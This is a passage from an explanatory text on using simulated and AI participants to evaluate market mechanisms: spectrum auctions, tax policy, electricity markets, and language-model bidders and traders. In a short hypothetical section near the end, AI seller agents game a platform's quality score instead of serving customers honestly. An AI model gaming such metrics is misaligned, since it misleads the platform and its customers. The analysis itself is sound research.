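Governments often sell radio spectrum in *clock auctions*. The auctioneer groups similar licences into products, announces a price for each product and asks every bidder how many licences it wants. If bidders want more of a product than is available, the auctioneer raises its price and runs another round. The auction ends when no product has excess demand.

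Two more rules complicate bidding. An *activity rule* gives each licence a number of points and prevents a bidder from requesting licences worth more points in total than in the round before. This stops bidders from holding back until the end. The auctioneer also refuses any request to drop a licence that would push demand for a product below supply, so that licences do not go unsold. If several bidders want to drop licences in the same round, the auctioneer may be able to accept only some of their requests.

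d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of choosing among these requests. Under *drop-by-bidder*, which Canada used in a real auction, the auctioneer puts the bidders in random order and processes all of one bidder's requests before moving on to the next. Under *drop-by-licence*, each licence that someone wants to drop is a separate request, and the auctioneer shuffles them all together. The alternative looks fairer, because each bidder is likely to get part of what it asked for.

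The main model has one full licence and four small ones, each with 60 per cent of the full licence's bandwidth. Two bidders have each been asking for three small licences. Demand exceeds supply by two, so the auctioneer can let them drop only two in total. The price of a small licence has risen from $7 million to $7.72 million, so it now costs more per unit of bandwidth than the full licence, which is priced at $12 million. Each bidder may now want to drop two small licences and take the full one.

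Suppose the full licence is worth 1 point and each small one 0.6. If both bidders try to switch under drop-by-bidder, one drops two small licences, which frees 1.2 points, and takes the full licence. It ends up with 1.6 points of spectrum, and the other keeps its three small licences, worth 1.8. Under drop-by-licence there are four separate requests, with a two-thirds chance that the first two come from different bidders. In that case, each bidder frees only 0.6 points, which is too few for the full licence, so neither gets it and each is left with two small licences worth 1.2 in total.

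### Making the auction small enough to learn

A real spectrum auction can have dozens of bidders, a rulebook of more than 50 pages and hundreds of rounds. Even with only ten possible bids in each of ten rounds, a single bidder has 10 billion possible bid sequences. The researchers therefore reduced the number of bidders and products and started the auction at the point where the drop rule mattered. They recommend choosing prices and increments so that an auction lasts at most ten rounds, since long auctions mostly repeat the same bids at slightly higher prices.

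Imposing a maximum number of rounds was a mistake. Every bidder got a bad payoff if the auction reached the limit, so weak bidders learned to threaten to keep bidding until then, and stronger bidders gave up a licence to stop them. It is safer to forbid bids that are certain to be worse than leaving the auction.

Bidders' valuations stayed private because bidders who knew each other's valuations often coordinated so well that the auction ended in one round. Each bidder had one, two, three, five or seven equally likely valuations, and its rival did not know which applied. A learner could choose any legal bid and was not limited to a list of bidding rules.

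Several adjustments to training also helped. A small penalty for bids that were unprofitable at current prices made learners choose sensibly between actions that would otherwise have earned the same. Without it, a bidder with no chance of winning might push up its rival's price for no reason and distort the revenue forecast. In one of the two algorithms, opponents made a random move 1 per cent of the time, so learners could not rely on perfect coordination. After training, each strategy was rounded to its most likely action in every situation. This made it feasible to search all deviations and calculate regret exactly, which is rarely possible in an applied study.

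The algorithm with random moves was a form of *counterfactual regret minimisation*. For every situation a bidder might face, it records how much better each possible bid would have done and shifts towards the bids with the most accumulated regret. The other, proximal policy optimisation, trains a neural network to make profitable bids more likely. The 1,000 runs covered every combination of 25 sets of valuations, two drop rules, two algorithms and ten random seeds. In 904 of them, neither bidder had any profitable deviation. Another 72 had a small total regret of up to 0.1, and the remaining 24 were discarded.

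### Opposite answers on revenue

For comparison, d'Eon and colleagues simulated straightforward bidders, who always ask for the set of licences that is most profitable at current prices and ignore later rounds. The table shows which drop rule came out higher on each measure:

| Bidders | Length of auction | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, straightforward | No difference | Drop-by-bidder | Drop-by-bidder |
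| Two, adapted, at least three valuations each | Drop-by-licence | Drop-by-licence | Drop-by-bidder |
| Three, adapted | Drop-by-bidder | Drop-by-bidder | Drop-by-bidder |

Straightforward bidders often tried to switch at the same time. Under drop-by-licence, this frequently left a licence unsold, which reduced both revenue and welfare. Adapted bidders avoided this outcome by not switching together, and no equilibrium under drop-by-licence involved a random draw between competing requests. In many games the bidders instead continued for more rounds, and prices rose. Under drop-by-bidder, they were still willing to risk the draw, which ended the auction immediately. The direct effect of drop-by-licence was to reduce revenue, but adaptation raised revenue by more than that loss.

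This reversal did not occur in every equilibrium. Some games had several equilibria, and drop-by-licence raised revenue in only some of them, so an analyst who found just one per game could have reached a different conclusion. When each bidder had only one possible valuation, the difference between the rules largely disappeared, because the bidders could predict each other and avoid the draw under either rule.

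The experiments with three bidders weaken the case for drop-by-licence further. These games also had a fifth small licence and price increases of 20 per cent per round instead of 5 per cent. Drop-by-bidder now gave longer auctions and more revenue, possibly because three bidders could safely try to switch together and go on competing afterwards. It isn't clear whether the extra bidder or the larger price steps made the difference. The evidence is also thinner, because the regret calculation finished within an hour for only 46 of 100 runs of counterfactual regret minimisation, though all 46 had a regret of 0.03 or less. Proximal policy optimisation, which had worked well with two bidders, mostly failed to approach an equilibrium.

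A government that wanted the highest revenue would therefore need to know how many serious bidders to expect and how fast prices will rise. A government that cared about welfare could choose drop-by-bidder in all three cases, and the simulation of straightforward bidders would have led it to the same choice.

The comparison also overstates the effect of adapting to a new rule. Straightforward bidding was not an equilibrium under either rule, so experienced bidders would probably not have been bidding that way before the change. A stricter test would start bidders with the equilibrium strategies from drop-by-bidder, switch the rule to drop-by-licence, and then let them adapt. Some of the gap in the table may come from a poor description of current behaviour, which better data on past auctions could correct without a search for new strategies.

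### How often the verdict changed

The following table adds introduction-based routing, the network-security protocol discussed earlier.

| Case | Strategies allowed | Verdict before adaptation | Verdict after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage charges | Six sizes of first-day order | Organisers expected higher charges to curb early buying | Early buying falls, but stays well above the target |
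| Basel rules | Banks' strategic choices in two market models | Critics considered the rules counterproductive | Largely beneficial |
| Emissions credits | 12 bidding rules | Trading is efficient, but consumers bear most of the cost | The same, with large firms' profits 4 to 10 per cent lower |
| Search advertising | Bidding a fraction of value | A low weight on quality maximises revenue | The same with up to 20 advertisers, a somewhat higher weight with 100 |
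| Radio licences, two bidders | Any legal bid | Drop-by-bidder is better for revenue and welfare | Drop-by-licence can raise more revenue, but welfare is lower |
| Routing protocol | Following or departing from the protocol | Highly resistant to attack | Still secure, with substantial but not full compliance |

Only the conclusion about revenue from radio licences clearly reversed with adaptation, and only in some equilibria with two bidders. For emissions credits, search advertising and routing, adaptation changed magnitudes or the best setting but not the main conclusion. The Basel rules and the storage charges fit neither group because the earlier conclusions were the opinions of critics and organisers, not the results of a fixed-behaviour simulation. The Basel critics may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to adaptation. The tournament's organisers were right about the direction of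 the effect but misjudged its size, which was enough to make the policy fail. A change in magnitude can therefore matter as much as a reversal when the designer has a target to meet.

Six cases are too few to estimate how often adaptation reverses a verdict, and researchers did not choose them at random. They tend to use this method where they already suspect strategic behaviour, and would rarely use it to study a rule that offers nobody an obvious way to gain. The 2017 article *Strategic Agent-Based Modeling of Financial Markets* recommends it for studying algorithmic trading, because models detailed enough for that purpose often cannot be solved analytically.

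Selection also happens within studies. For the radio auctions, researchers discarded and redrew valuations that made a game strategically uninteresting, such as those of a bidder too weak to win anything. They also started the auction at a point where both bidders had a reason to switch, whether or not equilibrium play would have led there. These are sensible ways to learn how a rule works, but they make the rule matter more often than it would in a random sample of auctions. Publication probably adds to the bias, since a reversal makes a more interesting paper than a confirmation, and a platform that finds its forecast unchanged has little reason to publish.

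These studies may also have missed reversals for other reasons. Most of them allowed only a handful of strategies, and participants with more options might have found ways to exploit a rule that appeared safe. Four of the six cases come from Wellman's group at Michigan or from researchers who worked with him on them, so they share methods and probably miss some of the same things. The evidence would be better if researchers chose the mechanisms in advance, published the fixed-behaviour forecast before searching for new strategies, and reported the result whether or not the verdict changed.

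## How well adapted strategies predict real people and firms

The simulated banks, carmakers and bidders in the previous section adapted as far as their programs allowed, but real participants may not. People often fail to bid optimally even in second-price auctions, which are easy to play well. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do, so bidding exactly what the item is worth to them is a best response to anything the others do. In an experiment by Kagel and Levin, which Shah and colleagues use as a benchmark, 67 per cent of bids were above what the item was worth to the bidder, 27 per cent matched it and 6 per cent were below.

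### Why people depart from equilibrium

Limited reasoning is part of the explanation. Bidders can easily see that a higher bid improves their chance of winning, but they often overlook its cost. Suppose an item is worth 50 to a bidder who bids 55, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Overbidding does harm only when that rival bid falls between 50 and 55. This happens in 5 per cent of auctions and then costs 2.5 on average, so the expected loss is 0.125 per auction. A person who plays a few dozen auctions may never notice such a small loss, though a simulated learner can discover it by playing a million.

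Habits and norms can also keep people away from a particular equilibrium. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and a learner that has practised only with copies of itself could settle on either. If it settles on the left, its strategy has zero regret in the simulator but would cause collisions in France, where people drive on the right.

People may also want things that the payoff leaves out. In the two-seller example, gaming the score raises a seller's earnings by 0.67, so a seller who would pay 1 to avoid feeling dishonest will keep serving. The analyst can include this aversion in the payoff, but needs evidence of how strong it is. Adjusting the assumed motives without evidence until the forecast looks right is no better than writing people's behaviour by hand.

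Finally, real participants have options that the simulator lacks, such as suing the platform, merging with a rival or lobbying to change the rule. Simulated participants cannot discover these options through more training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists the need for an accurate simulator among the main limits of the learning methods.

Firms may come closer to equilibrium than individuals when the stakes are high, because a company that spends hundreds of millions on radio licences can hire auction specialists. But its managers may care about market share or their own bonuses, so the company's profit can still be the wrong payoff to use in the simulation.

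### Ranking, magnitude and individual behaviour

How much these departures matter depends on what the analyst wants to predict. Suppose a simulation forecasts a net value to customers of 18 with an audit and 8 without, and the real figures are 14 and 6. The simulation overstates both values but ranks the two mechanisms correctly. A ranking is correct as long as the difference between the two errors, here 4 − 2 = 2, is smaller than the forecast gap, here 10. Mistakes about behaviour that affect both mechanisms in the same way largely cancel out in the comparison.

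Predicting individuals is even harder. A forecast that sellers game the mechanism half the time could be right on average whether half of them always do it or all of them do it every other day. The platform's revenue might be the same in both cases, but its investigators would need to know which is true, because watching particular sellers helps only in the first.

### Quantal response

*Quantal response* replaces the assumption that people always choose the best strategy with the assumption that they choose better strategies more often. In the most common version, the probability of strategy j is

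p(j) = e^(λ·U(j)) / [e^(λ·U(1)) + e^(λ·U(2)) + …]

where U(j) is its expected payoff and λ measures how precisely people respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they almost always choose the best strategy. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, everyone follows this formula, and each U(j) is the payoff against others who follow it too.

The analyst can keep the same empirical game and change only the solver. Starting from any mixture, the program calculates the payoffs from the table, puts them into the formula to get a new mixture, and repeats until the probabilities settle. In the three-bidder auction, everyone bids 0.3 in the Nash solution. With λ = 0.2, the probabilities settle at about 74 per cent for 0.3, 25 per cent for 0.5 and 1 per cent for 0.7.

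This can change which mechanism looks best. The following table shows results for the sellers from the earlier example, who can serve or game, under audits of different strengths. Net value is real value minus the cost of the audit, and λ is 3.

| Gaming score after audit | Gain from gaming | Gaming, Nash | Net value, Nash | Gaming, quantal response | Net value, quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
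| 14 (no audit) | 0.67 | 100% | 8 | 88% | 9.4 |
| 13 | 0.30 | 100% | 7 | 71% | 10.4 |
| 12 | −0.09 | 0% | 18 | 43% | 12.8 |
| 11 | −0.52 | 0% | 17 | 17% | 14.9 |
| 10 | −1.00 | 0% | 16 | 5% | 15.4 |

With perfectly rational sellers, the best audit is the weakest one that makes gaming unprofitable. But at a score of 12 a seller loses only 0.09 by gaming, and people who respond imprecisely will often make such a small mistake. Under quantal response, the best audit is therefore the strongest one in the table. A strong audit is better than none under both solutions, so the broad ranking is more reliable than the exact setting.

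The analyst has to estimate λ from data on similar decisions, and its value depends on the units of payment. If the payoffs change from pounds to pence, λ must be a hundred times smaller to give the same behaviour. The forecast also depends on how the analyst lists the strategies. If the table contained two almost identical ways of gaming, the formula would count them separately. With no audit and λ = 1, this would raise the predicted share of sellers who game from 66 to 80 per cent, while the Nash forecast would not change.

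A table built by searching for best responses may also lack the strategies that people choose by mistake. No rational bidder in the three-bidder auction would offer 0.7, so a search might never add that bid, and quantal response can give weight only to strategies in the table. The analyst should therefore include strategies that people are known to use, even unprofitable ones. Shah and colleagues reject quantal response for second-price auctions because, they say, it predicts errors spread evenly around the equilibrium, while people's errors are mostly overbids. They instead model bids as a mixture of equilibrium bids, overbids and underbids, with shares of 50, 40 and 10 per cent chosen to match one experiment.

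### Level-k reasoning

In *level-k* models, people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 participant follows a simple rule without thinking about the others. A level-1 participant plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 participant the best response to level 1, and so on.

An analyst can read these responses from the payoff table. Suppose that level-0 bidders in the three-bidder auction offer 0.7 because they mainly want to win. A bidder facing two such rivals earns the most, 29.9, by offering 0.5, so level-1 bidders offer 0.5. A bidder facing two level-1 rivals earns 36.9 by offering 0.3 and 36.8 by offering 0.5, so level-2 bidders offer 0.3. If 20 per cent of people are at level 0, 50 per cent at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2, the forecast is that these groups will offer 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, rather than that everyone will offer 0.3.

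The result depends heavily on how level 0 is defined. If level-0 bidders chose among the three fractions at random, level-1 bidders would already offer 0.3. When a rule changes, participants' behaviour under the old rule is a natural choice for level 0, and the first learner trained against that behaviour is then level 1. That learner may still be too sophisticated a player, because over millions of practice episodes it can find responses that a person thinking one step ahead would miss.

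### Taxing simulated workers

The AI Economist is one of the few projects that tested a mechanism on simulated participants and then on people. In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues simulated four workers on a map divided into quarters, mostly by water. The workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and use one unit of each to build a house. A worker earns 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins per house, depending on skill. Each extra coin adds less to a worker's utility than the one before.

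An episode has ten tax periods. At the end of each one, the government taxes the income earned in that period and divides the proceeds equally among the workers. The AI planner chose tax rates to maximise

social welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when all workers have the same wealth and 0 when one of them owns everything.

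Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with no taxes, the 2018 American federal schedule and a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

tax rate at income z = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α·e)

G is the weight society gives to people who earn more than z, α compares the number of people earning about z with the number earning more, and e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra coin. If G is 0.4, α is 2 and e is 0.5, the rate is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 per cent. If people respond twice as strongly, the rate falls to 23 per cent. The researchers estimated e from 30,000 recent observations of income and tax rates in the simulation.

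The workers adapted to every tax system, so the comparison did not assume fixed behaviour. The planner's equality–productivity score was 16 per cent higher than the score for the Saez formula, the next best. Compared with no taxes, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, which makes the combined score about 31 per cent higher.

Its advantage over Saez came partly from how the workers divided the labour. Less skilled workers learned to collect materials and sell them to the most skilled worker, who built most of the houses. Under the Saez taxes, the less skilled workers collected less, so the builder spent more time gathering its own materials. This reduced income from building and poorer workers' income from trade.

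The workers also learned, without being programmed to, to avoid tax by alternating between periods of high and low income. This reduces their tax when the rate falls at higher incomes, as it did over part of the range under both the planner's schedule and Saez's. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins and 20 per cent above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in total, while one who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 60. The planner kept its lead despite this behaviour.

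In the 2021 version, Zheng and colleagues also tested a much simpler economy, where workers make a single choice about how much to work. The planner's taxes closely matched the Saez formula, which is known to be optimal in that case. In the full economy with four workers, the improvement over Saez was 12 per cent. Zheng and colleagues considered only rational behaviour and warned against applying their conclusions to real economies.

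### The same taxes with human players

For the human experiment, the 2020 team recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Groups of four played five-minute games on the same map, with one game under each tax system, in random order. The players received $5 plus a bonus based on their utility, for an average of $11.26 in about half an hour. Most of the changes to the game made it easier for people to play:

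- Players could not trade, because none of the trading screens the team tried was usable enough.
- Only building counted as effort, and it cost 50 per cent more than in the simulation.
- The screen showed how many more houses would be profitable to build.
- The income brackets were a third of their original size, because people earned less than the simulated workers.

The AI planner produced the tax schedule, which the team named "Camelback" after its shape and used without further training or changes. Its equality–productivity score was similar to Saez's and significantly better than that of no taxes. With a second batch of players, the team compared the schedules on a weighted sum of utilities, in which a player with half as many coins counts twice as much. Camelback scored significantly better than all three alternatives on this measure, although the planner's usual objective was equality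 times productivity.

The experiment with people did not test the 16 per cent advantage, which came from a planner that could change the rates every period, so it did not show that the advantage disappears when people replace learners. Camelback had only been competitive with Saez in simulation, so the similar result with people is roughly what the simulation implied. The experiment also removed trade, through which the planner had helped poorer workers, so it could not show whether people would have divided the labour as the learners did.

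People blocked each other's access to materials and trapped rivals in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of trade, since a player who cannot sell to a neighbour has less reason to let the neighbour through. Retraining the learners without trade would have shown how much of the blocking came from the rules and how much from human nature.

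The results also depend on which games the researchers counted. They dropped 14 of the 125 games because total productivity was below 1,000 coins, usually a sign of connection problems or inactive players. But productivity was one of the outcomes they were studying, so this rule could also have removed games in which a tax had discouraged work.

### When strong play follows the wrong conventions

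Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory, but a player usually needs another's support to make progress. Players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they have to work out each other's intentions from their moves. A program trained only against itself may develop signals and expectations that no human player shares.

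Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that self-play alone is therefore not enough in games that require cooperation with people. Their method first trains a model to imitate human moves. It then searches for profitable strategies but penalises them for straying from the human model. In its simplest form, this kind of *human regularisation* gives

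p(j) proportional to h(j) · e^(λ·U(j))

where h(j) is the probability that a human would choose strategy j. If h is the same for every strategy, this is the quantal response formula. In effect, the method replaces random mistakes with human habits.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, two versions of the resulting program came first and third in a rating of playing strength. Both also averaged a higher score than every other participant who played more than two games. This shows that a program can stay close to human play and still be strong. But the tournament measured how well the program played with people, not how accurately it predicted them.

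*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) measured how often several search methods predicted the moves in 226 human games, and how well each method scored against a program that only imitated people. All the search methods predicted strong players better than weak ones. If the same holds in markets, adapted strategies should describe professional traders better than occasional users, and a simulation that includes both groups may need a separate behavioural model for each.

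Human regularisation slows the forecast change in the two sellers' behaviour. Suppose past records suggest that people serve 90 per cent of the time and game 10 per cent. With λ = 3 and no audit, the forecast share of gaming is 45 per cent, compared with 88 per cent under ordinary quantal response. Human regularisation also solves the problem of duplicate strategies, since two versions of gaming would share the 10 per cent. But the records come from the old rule. If the new rule changes what people regard as normal, the human model brings back the error that adaptation was supposed to correct. The analyst could reduce the model's influence in forecasts for later years, when people have had more time to change their habits.

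### Designing a rule around models of people

An analyst can also use models of human behavior instead of equilibrium when choosing a mechanism. Koster and colleagues did this in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), using a game about sharing money. Each player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a public fund. The fund grows, and a redistribution rule then divides it among the players. The rule can depend on how many coins each player started with and how many they contributed. In some games all players start with 10 coins, and in others some start with fewer.

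Equilibrium predicts contributions to such a fund poorly. Suppose the fund grows by 60 per cent and four players share it equally. A player who contributes one coin gets back 1.6/4 = 0.4 coins, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. In experiments of this kind, people usually contribute something, and the amount varies with the rules and how others behave. A designer who assumed selfish players would underestimate contributions and might reject a rule that works well in practice.

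Koster and colleagues measured what people contributed under three standard rules, one of which shared the fund equally regardless of contributions. They then used models of human players to design a new rule, aiming for one that people would prefer. Choosing a rule by people's preferences avoids deciding in advance how much equality is worth compared with total wealth.

The weakness is that the models are least reliable for rules unlike any that people have played under, and the designer's search includes such rules. The designer may therefore choose a rule because the models wrongly predict that it will work well. The designer has to test the chosen rule with new human players, and should then use their choices to help train the next version of the models.

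### Electricity prices

A simulation published before a reform is a much harder test than a laboratory game, because nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome. In 2001 England and Wales replaced their wholesale electricity market with one in which companies mostly trade directly with each other and a separate process settles the remaining imbalances. Bunn and Oliveira (2001), in *Agent-based simulation*, modelled each power station in the new system and drew conclusions about prices and strategy before the system began.

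A fair comparison with later prices would have to account for everything else that changed, such as fuel costs, demand and the number of power stations. The analyst could rerun the original model with the actual values of these factors but keep the companies' learning rules unchanged. Any remaining error would then be better evidence of how well the model predicted behaviour.

*Can agent-based models forecast spot prices in electricity markets?* (2014) compared simulated and actual prices at 19 points in New Zealand's electricity network. The simulated generators used a simple learning rule that made them more likely to repeat offers that had paid well. Given data on fuel costs, demand and the network, the model closely matched weekly prices once it accounted for stored water. A simulated generator also learned to exploit its position when a broken power line left it without effective competition.

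This evidence about magnitudes is encouraging, and the method behind it is far less demanding than finding an equilibrium. However, the companies already knew the rules of the market being compared, so matching prices there does not show that the same learners would adapt to a new market as quickly as real companies, or in the same direction.

### Canada's 3800 MHz auction

Regulators can also reconstruct a past auction and ask what another rule would have achieved. Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* for Canada's 2023 auction of 3800 MHz radio licences, which sold 4,099 licences to 20 bidders. They assumed short-sighted bidders, like the straightforward ones in the previous section, rather than looking for an equilibrium. The simulated bidders could choose only from combinations based on those requested in the real auction by the bidders they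 represented, and they never increased their demand for a product after reducing it.

The last assumption required the researchers to smooth the data, because real bidders sometimes did go back to products they had given up. They then estimated the lowest valuations consistent with the smoothed bids and reran the auction with these valuations. Four of the five firms they examined won exactly the same licences as in reality, and the fifth came close. Simulated revenue was $1.90 billion, 6 per cent below the real auction's $2.03 billion. The same method gave a shortfall of 10 per cent for the 2021 auction of 3500 MHz licences. Using the lowest valuations that fit the data should produce low revenue.

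The match on licences is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers estimated and checked the model on the same auction, as they acknowledge. They argue that this is acceptable because they want to study only that auction. But they want to predict its outcome under a different rule, and the economic models that Sargent criticised also fit well under old rules but predicted poorly under new ones.

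The new rule would let firms choose how quickly to build their networks by committing to a low, medium or high level of coverage for each licence. Prices would rise less often for the higher levels. In a simulation with five firms, the rule extended coverage to 3.3 million more people within five years and reduced revenue by 16 per cent. In the paper's figures, the average loss of revenue was about $234 million and the average building cost was $152 million, so the loss seems to have been larger than the extra cost of building, although the paper describes it as smaller.

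Short-sighted bidding is a risky assumption here because the rule creates new reasons to plan ahead. A firm might commit to high coverage to get a licence at a lower price, then build late and ask the regulator for more time. The simulated firms always build what they promise. The radio-auction study in the previous section found that replacing straightforward bidders with adapted ones could reverse the conclusion about revenue. The same reversal might not happen in Canada, but the valuations from this study could be used to find out, and the researchers suggest using them to look for approximate equilibria.

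### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments with people are expensive, and language models could replace the human participants. Shah and colleagues tested this with five models in seven auction formats. Few of the original human experiments had published individual bids, so the researchers reconstructed human behaviour from published averages and percentages. They measured error as the average distance between actual and theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid. The table shows four of the formats. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value.

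| Bidders | Private values, first-price | Private values, second-price | Common value, first-price | Common value, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | 47.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 60.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 32.3 |

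First-price auctions were harder than second-price ones for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as they are for people. Across the five private-value formats, the same format was harder for both GPT-4o and people in eight of ten pairs. In a simulated online marketplace, the decisive bid came in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed closing time, but in only 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction. Field studies of eBay and early Amazon auctions had also found more late bidding when the closing time was fixed.

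The size and direction of the errors were much less reliable. About 92 per cent of people's incorrect bids in the private-value second-price auction were too high, while 81 per cent of GPT-4o's were too low. Two of the models did not reproduce even the ordering. Llama-3-8B, a small model, made large errors in the opposite order to people's. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly with private values and so made too few errors to show which format people would find harder. Greater ability can therefore make a model a worse substitute for human participants, so an analyst cannot assume that a newer model will be a better one.

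One test was whether the models could predict the effect of a change in wording. People bid more truthfully in a second-price auction when the instructions describe it as a clock showing a rising price, with each bidder deciding when to drop out. The same change reduced GPT-4o's error from 11.8 to 6.2 per cent and Claude's from 8.1 to 7.1, but raised Gemini's from 5.0 to 9.3. Shah and colleagues explain the exception by noting that Gemini was already close to truthful bidding, which would explain why it didn't improve but not why its error nearly doubled.

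They recommend first checking that several models each reproduce known human results, then using those models to screen candidate mechanisms, and finally testing the best candidates on people. A human study similar to their GPT-4o experiments would cost roughly $15,000, so the screening adds little to the total cost.

However, the models preserve the ranking of formats by how difficult they are to play correctly, while a seller usually wants to know which format brings in more money. With private values and bidders who are indifferent to risk, first-price and second-price auctions should in theory raise the same revenue on average. People tend to bid too much in both, but GPT-4o tends to bid too much in the first-price auction and too little in the second-price one. A seller who relied on its bids would probably overestimate the revenue advantage of the first-price format, even though those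 bids correctly show that it is the harder of the two to play.

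## When the real participants are AI agents

Language models are unreliable substitutes for human bidders, but people increasingly use them to negotiate, bid and set prices. When the participants in a market are language models, the analyst can run those same models in the simulator instead of guessing how they behave.

The forecast can still be wrong. A provider can update a model at any time, and two owners can give the same model different instructions. The models can also reason about the rules, sometimes using published theory. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) report in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* that models sometimes named the allocation mechanism they faced and its best strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither.

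### Run the deployed models or search for the best strategy

One approach is to put the deployed models into the simulator with the instructions, memory and tools their owners would give them. The other is to ignore the particular models and use the methods described earlier to search for the most profitable strategy any agent could adopt.

Suppose the two sellers on the platform are AI agents, and in trial runs each games the new score 10 per cent of the time. The first approach forecasts an average real value of 18.8, close to the 20 that honest sellers provide. The second forecasts that both will always game the score and that real value will fall to 8.

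The first forecast may be accurate on launch day, but gaming still earns more than serving, so an owner who compares results has a reason to rewrite the prompt or switch to another model. The second forecast accounts for such changes but not for agents making mistakes or refusing to cheat. Developers train many models to refuse dishonest requests, so the agents might never buy fake reviews, however profitable that would be.

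The analyst can combine the approaches by treating each model and its prompt as one strategy in the payoff table, as the supply-chain study did with the tournament programs. Training a new strategy against the equilibrium of that table then shows how much an owner could gain by replacing its agent. *Game of Phones* (2026) did the first part for simulated scam calls. It estimated a payoff table from conversations between models playing scammers and models playing "baiters", solved for the equilibrium mix of tactics, and compared it with the mix the models actually used.

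### Double auctions with language-model traders

In the double auctions described here, all traders can see every offer and accept the best one from the other side. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that human traders who know only their own values soon trade at prices close to the *competitive equilibrium*, the price at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models. Each market had 11 buyers, with values from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers with costs over the same range. The competitive price was therefore $2.00, with six trades per round. Each market ran for five rounds of up to 300 turns, and the program gave each turn to a random trader who had not yet traded. All the traders in a market used the same model, and each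 model played ten markets.

In the table, price dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

| Traders | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Efficiency, round 1 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 79% | 91% |
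| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 47% | 67% |
| People (Smith) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | – | – |

None of the models converged fully. GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily towards the competitive price, as people had, but in the last round its prices were still about three times as dispersed as people's. The two larger models showed no sustained improvement.

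Struski and colleagues conclude that these markets are less efficient than human ones, although they give no efficiency figure for Smith's traders, whose results appear to come from a single session. The number of trades supports this conclusion, at least for the larger models. Five trades can capture every possible gain, because the buyer and seller in a sixth would both value the good at $2.00. Smith's traders made at least five trades in every round, while GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8.

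GPT-5.4 traders mostly improved on the best offer by one cent at a time and waited to accept an offer until the gap between the two sides had almost closed. Closing a gap of $1 this way takes about 100 improvements, and the round could end first, so a higher turn limit might have produced more trades. Gemini 3.1 Pro traders accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents on average.

A search for the best strategies would probably have missed this waste, because well-adapted traders would not leave so many profitable trades undone. Running the models as they are reveals the waste but may exaggerate how long it would last. For example, when GPT-5.4 sellers made the first offer, GPT-5.4 buyers almost always opened by bidding the full value of the good to them. A seller who accepted such a bid would take the entire gain from the trade, so an owner who noticed the pattern could exploit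 it with a very simple program. The buyers' owners would then have to change their agents.

The choice of model can also change which mechanism looks best. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the values and costs of four buyers and four sellers the same across five trading rules. The table shows efficiency under three of them. In a call market, traders submit sealed offers and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs traders at random and each makes one proposal.

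| Model | Call market | Double auction | Bilateral bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3% | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 89.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 81.4% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 35.2% | 81.0% |

A designer who tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5 would choose the double auction, but the results for the other three models favour the call market. A platform whose users bring their own models should therefore test each rule with several models, and also with mixtures of models, which neither study did.

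### Matching without prices

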